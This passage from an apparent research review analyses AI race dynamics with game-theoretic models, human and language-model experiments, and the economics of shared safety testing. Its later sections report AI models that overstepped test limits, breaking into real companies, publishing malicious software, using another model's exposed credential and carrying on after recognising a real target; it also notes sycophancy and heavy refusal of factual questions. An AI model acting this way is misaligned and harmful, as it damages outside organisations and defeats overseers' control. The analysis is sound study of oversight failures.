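Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a further reason to worry about delay. It studies firms that choose when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, there is an upper limit on how far development goes. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, development can go past that limit and the risk of ruin rises.

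This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their 2013 model, a team that learns how close its rival is can only cut its own safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to reward restraint and punish a breach. An outside inspector might well reveal both how capable a company is and whether it is keeping its word. Openness should therefore help most where companies already have an understanding to enforce, and it could do harm where they don't.

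### Racing when waiting gives no protection

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted in December 2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to race. The model's players are two states, and their race ends when one of them deploys AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*, while the other gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose *D*.

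Let π be the probability that the system is safe, and suppose the winner takes everything. The first mover expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the second mover expects −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so a player's choice between first and second place depends only on whether π*V* is greater than *I*.

For example, let π be 0.8, *I* 10, *D* 200 and *V* 40. Going first is worth 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and going second is worth −40. Each player would rather go first, even though it expects a loss. It prefers going first whenever *V* is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If *D* rises to 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at a loss.

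The comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. Each would then get 0, which is better than −18 or −40. With this case included, the example would be a stag hunt, because a player that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too. Tan excludes this case by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default, and contrasts this with the RAND model, where the players still choose whether to accelerate.

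In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader controls the hazard. If it slows down while ahead, the hazard falls, and its rival can see this and respond in kind. Tan's player, by contrast, does not reduce the hazard by waiting, because its rival will deploy an equally unsafe system anyway and has no later move in which to respond. The follower also keeps earning profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Tan's it loses the contest for good. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, companies face a similar trap. Once the market is large enough, they race for AGI even though the expected value is negative.

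The catastrophe term reappears if a player thinks it is safer than its rival, but it then favours racing. Suppose the player in the example puts its own chance of deploying safely at 85% and its rival's at 80%. Going first now seems to reduce the risk of a loss of 200 by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy however small the prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to deploy first.

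Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two remedies that do. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys. It would have to equal 2*D* to make a player wait as long as the two players would jointly want. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral on that scale against global ruin, though smaller sums would still delay deployment. The other is to share the prize. In the example with *D* at 200, guaranteeing the second mover about 44% of the prize would be enough.

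Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes move from racing to pacing without a change in payoffs. Between the cutoffs in their model, the same payoffs support both, so an understanding between the firms could be enough. Much depends on whether a single deployment will decide the race. So far, developers have released one model after another and their rivals have had time to respond, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. If developers came to believe that the next system would be decisive, their situation would look more like the one Tan describes. In that case, Tan expects verification to calm the early stages of the race, but also expects a firm that is behind to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it sees that its rival is about to finish.

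### How far the results carry over

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem covers two firms, but several are working at the frontier of AI. A threat to race for ever would then punish the firms that had kept their word as well as the one that broke it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed.

The firms are also alike in everything except their current capability. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down lets its follower catch up, which a real company would find hard to explain to its investors. Stafford and Trager (2022) study another bargain between unequal rivals, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. When the rewards of being first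 are high, such rivals avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, and one optimist can prevent pacing here, as in the Careful and Fast game. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.400, so it will race. Shared uncertainty also weakens the case for pacing. If the firms are sure that the hazard is 0.7, racing is worth 0.370. If they think it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.4, the average is still 0.7, but racing is worth 0.397 because they gain more in the harmless case than they lose in the dangerous one. Racing is then worth as much as it would be at a known hazard of 0.52, barely above the lower cutoff. The calculation ignores anything the firms might learn by waiting, which would favour going slowly.

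The model assumes that safety progress comes from outside at speed *g*, which neither firm can raise. In practice, developers fund a good deal of safety research themselves. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing would be worth 0.435 to each firm instead of 0.400, but if one firm paid for the whole improvement, its rival would still get half of the benefit. Best-response reasoning would therefore probably lead both firms to spend too little on safety research, a second cooperation problem that the model leaves out.

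The firms care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society, and they may not need to care much. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer to race, but they would prefer to pace if each counted a disaster as a further loss of more than about 0.38, slightly less than a firm is worth when both pace. But concern for others gives a developer a reason to hold back only if it believes that doing so makes the world safer. Tan's saviour cares about the catastrophe as much as anyone, and that concern is why it races.

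## Experiments in which people and language models play a development race

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how dangerous racing is and always act on that knowledge, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid online participants to run rival technology companies in a short race. The payoffs are simple enough that players' choices can be compared with what theory predicts.

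In each round, two players simultaneously choose between Safe development, which moves their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. Each then sees what the other chose. Unsafe also earns more money immediately. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it takes nine rounds on average and the players don't know which will be the last. The company that has gone further wins 100 units, and if they tie, each gets 50.

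The penalty for unsafe development comes only at the end of the race, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If two companies tie, each faces its own risk of a setback. A company that finishes behind faces none, however often it chose Unsafe, and loses nothing if the winner suffers a setback. The risk is therefore private rather than shared, which is the experiment's main limitation as evidence about catastrophes that would strike every developer.

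### What the payoffs predict

Suppose each player picks one action and keeps to it for the whole race. If *m* is the maximum risk, the expected earnings over an average of nine rounds are:

- two Safe players: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each;
- two Unsafe players: (1 − *m*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *m*) each;
- a lone Unsafe player, who wins: (1 − *m*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *m*);
- that player's Safe rival: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

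Unsafe is the best response to a Safe rival when *m* is below about 0.515, because 121.6(1 − *m*) is then more than 59. It is the best response to an Unsafe rival when *m* is below about 0.921, because 68(1 − *m*) is then more than 5.4. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when *m* is below 0.515. Mutual Safe play is also an equilibrium between 0.515 and 0.921, and it is the only one above 0.921. When *m* is below about 0.132, two Unsafe players also earn more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma.

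| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Lone Safe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Unsafe always best, and better for both |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

None of the three versions is a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between 13.2% and 51.5%. The two stag hunts require very different levels of trust. At a maximum risk of 60%, Safe is the better choice only if the rival is more than 68% likely to choose Safe. At 90%, a likelihood of 3% is enough.

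Players in the experiment could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes always choosing Safe harder to sustain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe only in the first round and stay half a step ahead to the end. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90%, that player faces a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 units instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these available, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any version. Unsafe play is the equilibrium at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and at 90% the only equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy.

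They also simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. At the simulation's main settings, 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of choices are Unsafe at the three levels of risk, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same race.

### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards.

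| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Prediction of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People were more careful than predicted at the two lower risks and far less careful at the highest. Unsafe play was predicted to almost vanish as the risk rose from 60% to 90%, but it stayed the same. At the highest risk, a winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. The simulation comes close to the human figures only if strategies spread almost regardless of their payoffs and players often switch at random, so payoffs alone explain rather little of what people did.

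Before collecting data, the researchers registered two hypotheses, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The researchers later added the 10% version, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison. But 69% of those players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

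The opponent's most recent choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. Such copying is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes the result more credible. The result is still somewhat uncertain, because the effect shrinks and just misses statistical significance in a second analysis that accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe.

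### Falling behind

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead (*p* = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate instead links being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

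The effect of a player's position in the race is also hard to separate from the effect of their disposition. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the players in front will tend to be those who were already most willing to choose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This difference in disposition could hide an effect of falling behind on players' choices, and only an experiment that put some players behind at random could measure that effect cleanly.

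The game's rules gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. A player who stayed behind never faced a setback, so choosing Unsafe carried no risk unless it closed the gap. A real company's unsafe system would be dangerous even if the company were behind.

If laggards are nonetheless more inclined to take risks, an agreement that held every company at its present distance from the leader would place the greatest burden on the companies least likely to keep it. The leader would do better to offer terms under which the others can catch up, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, or to compensate them for staying behind. Compensation has some experimental support. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier game in which three rich and three poor players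 had to raise a fixed sum together to avoid a common loss. Without communication, the rich continued to give much less than the poor. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means, the poor trusted them, and groups avoided the loss far more often.

If companies copy one another as these players did, one lagging company's breach of an agreement could lead others to breach it too, even if they had no wish to race. Restraint could also spread, but only if rivals can see that the leader has slowed down.

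### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the two-player race with seven language models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. People averaged 56%.

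GPT-5.4-nano's average is therefore close to the human average, but averages don't show how differently people and models played. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used one of three mostly Safe patterns in 95% of cases and Opus 5 always used one of two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Sonnet 5 did, but the gap between the companies mattered most for GPT-5-nano. The Gemini models became more careful as the maximum risk rose, whereas GPT-5-nano's rate stayed between 12% and 15%.

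Opus 5 is the most interesting case for joint reasoning. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. If it also rarely chose Unsafe at 60%, as its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests, it reached the outcome that was better for both companies in every version. A team reasoner would do the same, but so would a best-response player that expected its opponent, a copy of itself, to choose as it did.

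Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than attitude to risk had on people. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, instead of disliking it, raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gambles people had accepted before the race were practically unrelated to how they played it. A model's play in such a game therefore depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

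Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of competitors, but this is weak evidence that the number doesn't matter, since larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions. When its instructions gave the executive no personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as the falling-behind account predicts. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the sorting problem again, because a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in front.

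It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. A larger model may well do better, but a plausible series of moves is poor evidence that a model was weighing the risks.

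*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between language models more broadly, with similarly mixed results. It turned entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six two-player games, and gave them to 15 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Playing against copies of themselves, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios overall, 57% of stag hunts and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made most models more self-interested, and with only the numbers, the models chose defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, about 91% of the time. Telling the models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage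 points. But in chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, allowing messages raised the rate of mutual disasters from 6% to 26%, and allowing contracts raised it to 38%, because models that expected the other side to yield often pressed on. Scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other, so the results against copies somewhat overstate how well the models cooperate.

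### If the disaster struck everyone

If a setback hit both companies, the race would change in a way that depends on whether a second Unsafe company adds to the danger. Suppose first that it does not, so a single disaster has probability *m* whether one company always chooses Unsafe or both do. A Safe company with an Unsafe rival then expects 5.4(1 − *m*) instead of a certain 5.4. Choosing Unsafe too would give it 68(1 − *m*), which is more unless disaster is certain. The upper threshold of 0.921 therefore disappears, and mutual Unsafe play remains an equilibrium however great the danger. Safe development no longer protects a company from its rival, which is the trap that Tan describes. The lower threshold stays at 0.515, because a lone Unsafe company bears the same risk as before.

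If each company's Unsafe choices instead create a separate danger to both companies, wherever that company finishes, two players who always choose Unsafe each expect 68(1 − *m*)², and a Safe player with an Unsafe rival expects 5.4(1 − *m*). Comparing the two payoffs cancels a common factor of 1 − *m*, so both thresholds are the same as in the private game. However, mutual safety becomes better than mutual racing once *m* passes about 0.07, instead of 0.13.

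That shift suggests a direct test of the two ways of reasoning. Let players choose one action for the whole race at a maximum risk of 10%, once with private setbacks and once with separate dangers to both:

| Setback | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Lone Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| Common | 59 | 109.4 | 55.1 | 4.9 |

A best-response player chooses Unsafe in both games. A team reasoner who trusts her partner chooses Unsafe in the private game and Safe in the common one. The level of altruism that explained cooperation in the earlier Careful and Fast game would not produce this switch, because a player who gives 40% weight to her partner's earnings still chooses Unsafe in both games. Few people will notice the gap between 55 and 59, so an experimenter would need to make the differences larger.

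Climate researchers already use a game to study shared disasters. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which each of six players received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they could lose the rest in a catastrophe. Even when the catastrophe was 90% likely, only about half the groups raised enough, although an equal share was just half of each player's money.

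Groups find it much harder to avoid disaster when they are uncertain where the danger begins. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which 80% of groups avoided disaster when they knew the required total was exactly 150. That fell to 40% when the total could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160. In their own experiment, with 240 people, a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to within 10% of the expected total encouraged cooperation but did not reliably prevent disaster. A warning that narrowed it only to within 30% did not help. Players in such games also tended to give less than they had pledged when the target was uncertain. AI developers have no agreed figure for the capability at which racing becomes dangerous, so their situation is closer to that of the groups that failed.

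However, an experiment on shared AI risk would need both a prize for coming first, which the climate games lack, and a common disaster, which the AI race game lacks. It should include more than two companies, which is practical, since *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used groups of up to 11. Some randomly chosen companies should start behind, to test the claim about laggards. Players should be able to make promises, and in some groups they should discover a breach only several rounds later, to show how much a delay in detection matters. Asking players what they expect their rivals to do would help distinguish team reasoning from simple trust.

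### Online participants and executives

The experiment's 56% rate of Unsafe play is not an estimate of how often companies will cut corners. Participants were 28 years old on average and played for a few minutes against one anonymous stranger they would never meet again. The prize in the AI race was £2, and the whole bonus could not exceed £5. An executive at a frontier developer deals with the same rivals for years, answers to a board and has advisers who can calculate the odds. It is unclear whether companies would cut corners more or less often than the participants did, because better advice might bring executives closer to the equilibrium, in which players are careless at some levels of risk and careful at others.

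Comparisons within the experiment are more likely to carry over to AI companies than the rates of unsafe choices. If ordinary people with no investors and almost nothing at stake match a rival's unsafe choices, the habit does not depend on AI executives being unusually ruthless. Competitive pressure from investors and staff could strengthen it. But executives can call one another, hire inspectors or ask for regulation, while participants facing an unsafe rival could only choose Unsafe themselves or fall further behind.

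The players' insensitivity to risk is harder to generalise to AI developers. Losing £2 may not frighten players enough to change their behaviour, whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Executives who believed that a disaster would kill them might respond much more strongly to that difference, but executives who doubted the estimate might not respond at all. Running the same race with managers from technology companies would show whether experience changes the pattern, although it could not reproduce the stakes.

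## Shared testing: common contractors and developers who test each other's models

Frontier developers hire outside contractors to test their models, and several use the same ones. A contractor can build a realistic imitation of a company's computer network and use it to test models from four or five developers. This costs less than building one for each developer and makes the results easier to compare. Pooled evaluation, in which developers share a test environment, a contractor or results, also creates a shared risk, because a fault in a shared environment affects every developer that uses it.

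### A check that nobody buys

Suppose five developers use one contractor's test environment. It has a 30% chance of containing a fault that would cost each developer 10. Any developer can pay 2 for a check that finds the fault 60% of the time, and once anyone finds it, the contractor repairs it for everyone.

A check lowers its buyer's expected loss by 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8, which is less than the price, so nobody buys one. But the same check saves the five developers a total of 9. A second, independent check helps only if the first has missed the fault, which happens 40% of the time, so it saves the group 3.6. A third would save 1.44, which is less than it costs, so the group does best with two checks.

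| Checks | Chance that a fault remains | Group's expected loss | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 12% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.96 | 6 | 6.96 |

Economists call the check a public good because all five developers benefit from it at once and the buyer can't exclude the others. The game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Not buying is each developer's best response whatever the others do, since a check is worth even less to a developer whose rivals already check. Yet if all five bought one, each would bear about 2.03 in costs and remaining risk, compared with 3 if nobody did.

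Developers who ask "what should we do?" can work out the right number of checks but not who should buy them. Gold and Sugden's argument for team reasoning requires one best combination of actions, and there are ten equally good ways to pick two buyers out of five. If the developers could not talk and each bought a check with the same probability, the best probability would be about 52%, for an expected total of 7.5 instead of 6.4. Splitting the bill is a neater solution, since two checks would cost each developer 0.8 and leave it an expected loss of 0.48. The contractor could run the checks itself and add 0.8 to each customer's fee, but the customers would have to trust that it had run them.

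Even at a lower price, developers may fail to check. At a price of 1.5, a single check is worth buying but a second is not, so each developer wants one of the others to buy it, as in the game of chicken. If all five follow the same equilibrium strategy, each buys with a probability of only about 7%, and 68% of the time nobody checks. At the original price of 2, a check is worth its price to the buyer once the chance of a fault exceeds one third, so bad news from elsewhere can lead a free rider to buy one.

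### Total, weakest and best effort

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods combine people's efforts in different ways. Some depend on the total effort. Others depend on the weakest effort, such as the sea defences of a low island where each landowner builds the stretch along his own shore and the water comes in at the lowest point. Others depend on the best effort, such as defence against a single incoming missile, where several batteries fire and one hit is enough.

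Suppose that complete success would save each of five developers 1.8, and that each gives up 1 by contributing. If the result depends on their total effort, each contribution achieves a fifth of it.

| What counts | What self-interested developers do | Joint optimum | Parts of testing it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Nobody contributes, because the contributor saves only 0.36 | All five contribute | Reading records of tests, writing new test tasks |
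| Weakest effort | Each contributes only if it expects all the others to | All five contribute | Keeping models under test away from real systems, public trust in testing |
| Best effort | One contributes, and each prefers that another does | One contributes | Diagnosing a fault, designing a test that others can copy |

These three problems call for different remedies. Reading test records is a prisoner's dilemma, and developers that want more records read could split the cost. Diagnosing a fault is a game of chicken, and developers would do better to pay one capable investigator and have it publish the results. Containment is a stag hunt, and developers need a minimum standard and some assurance that everyone meets it, since extra care by the most careful developer achieves nothing. In the example, it is worthwhile for a developer to secure its own part only if it thinks each of the other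 four is more than about 86% likely to do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, found a small case of one developer's lapse spreading to another. In late July 2026, it found 19 events in which models from two developers had gone beyond the scope of a test. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that in one of these events, its model GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that the other developer's model had left exposed. AISI had given the models internet access for realism but had not told them explicitly how they could and could not use it. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August.

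### Four developers and one contractor

A larger failure had been developing at Irregular, a private contractor founded in 2023. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during tests that used its environments. In the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, a model had to break into simulated computers and retrieve hidden information. The models should have been confined to the simulation, but the machines had live internet access. In one scenario, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site.

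All three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July involved Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had affected outside organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's production database and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

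Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed that company's internal systems, according to a person who spoke to Mann (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google says the model stopped itself each time.

| Developer | Outside organisations entered | When the developer learned of it | When it spoke publicly |
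|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Late July or earlier | Early August, after a press report |
| Google | 3 | Late July or earlier | 18 September, after a press report |

The organisations in the table may overlap, because models from different developers attacked the same domain.

The companies divide the blame differently. In a statement quoted in The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that its engineers chose the clashing name and attributes the mistake to "human oversight". Anthropic said that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and that it had told the models in its instructions that there was none. Either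 company could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs or read more of the transcripts. Anthropic promised to make its fixes as though it alone were responsible. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer.

Free-riding could explain part of this. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At the rate Anthropic found, someone reading 1,000 of its transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an affected run. A 60% chance, as in the five-developer example, would have required reading about 21,500. That is a lot of work for one customer, and much of the benefit would have gone to its rivals.

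But testing whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet should take little effort, and each of the four developers had enough reason of its own to do it. Nobody did, and it looks more like each side assumed the other had done it than like deliberate free-riding. Contracts and internal messages could help show which it was. If free-riding was the cause, we would expect developers to have checked Irregular's environments less carefully than the ones they ran themselves.

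The companies passed on warnings quickly once somebody had found the fault. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced a separate incident in its own test environment. This fits the example, in which a check becomes worth running when the chance of a fault exceeds one third. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Finding the fault took longer, since Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. If anyone had read and acted on the records of Google's test at the time, the other developers could have had about two months' more warning.

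Developers had less incentive to tell the public. Disclosure helps others look for the same fault, but most of the embarrassment falls on the company that discloses. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular notified the affected developers, and confirmed its incidents only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google had made sure the three companies it entered knew about the incidents, and Irregular had already warned its affected customers, so the silence probably did them little harm. But it left developers that use other contractors with less to learn from.

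Irregular published its own account in August. It said that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had yet to make any. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, and argued that those already public were "not materially separate" because they came from a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. A customer needs the number of incidents to judge how likely another fault is, and so whether a check is worth buying.

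OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless kept working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. That may be sensible, because a contractor that has just repaired a serious fault could be safer than one nobody has examined.

### Harm outside the group of developers

Anthropic began its review in response to an incident that did not involve Irregular. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in its own environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets and had no part in the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July.

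OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face. It had missed earlier chances to act. An internal team saw a model using the internet without permission in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test that was misusing an internal service, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

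No rival shared this environment, so OpenAI could not have been relying on another developer to check it. But a company that tests alone can still check too little if others bear the harm. Suppose one developer has its own environment, with the same 30% chance of a fault and the same price for a check. A fault costs the developer 10 and an outside company 50. The first check costs 2 and saves the two companies 10.8 together, but the developer doesn't buy it because its own share of the saving is 1.8. If it had to compensate the outside company in full, it would buy two checks.

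If a fault does 50 in harm to outsiders on top of the developers' own 50, the best number of checks for the five developers in the shared environment also rises, from two to three. Developers who reasoned perfectly as a team, but counted only themselves as members, would run one check too few. The real incident harmed OpenAI too, and it later paused some of its training, so it had reasons of its own to be more careful.

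OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its models had done. It limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack but not the weeks in which OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. The only public account of those weeks comes from OpenAI, which conceded in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

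### Testing a rival's models

A year earlier, in the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's released models without a contractor. Each ran its own alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves and not just what it can do. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on the same day, 27 August.

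Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time in some tests, while o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but made more false statements.

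Each company spent staff time and gave up some control over how the public saw its models. Each also let a competitor learn about its weak points and, by publishing, revealed some of how it tests. The exercise covered only released models, so neither company handed over its most valuable secrets.

The exchange had a better chance of succeeding than a voluntary check on a common environment, because each company could withhold something the other wanted. Suppose testing a rival's model lowers the tester's payoff by 2 and raises the rival's by 3. If both test, each gains 1. If only one tests, it loses 2 and its rival gains 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but two companies that expect to repeat the exchange can keep it going, because either can refuse the next round.

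The developers also have to trust each other to test honestly. A tester might exaggerate its rival's faults to win customers, or overlook some in the hope of similar treatment. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is evidence against exaggeration, but it can't rule out mutual leniency. The arrangement does have the advantage that each company faced tests its rival had designed. In a model by Truong, Wang and colleagues, developers who know which tasks a public test contains specialise in those and neglect others that matter to society. They propose choosing test tasks at random, which in effect keeps them private. Shared tests are therefore a public good that becomes less informative once developers start training for it.

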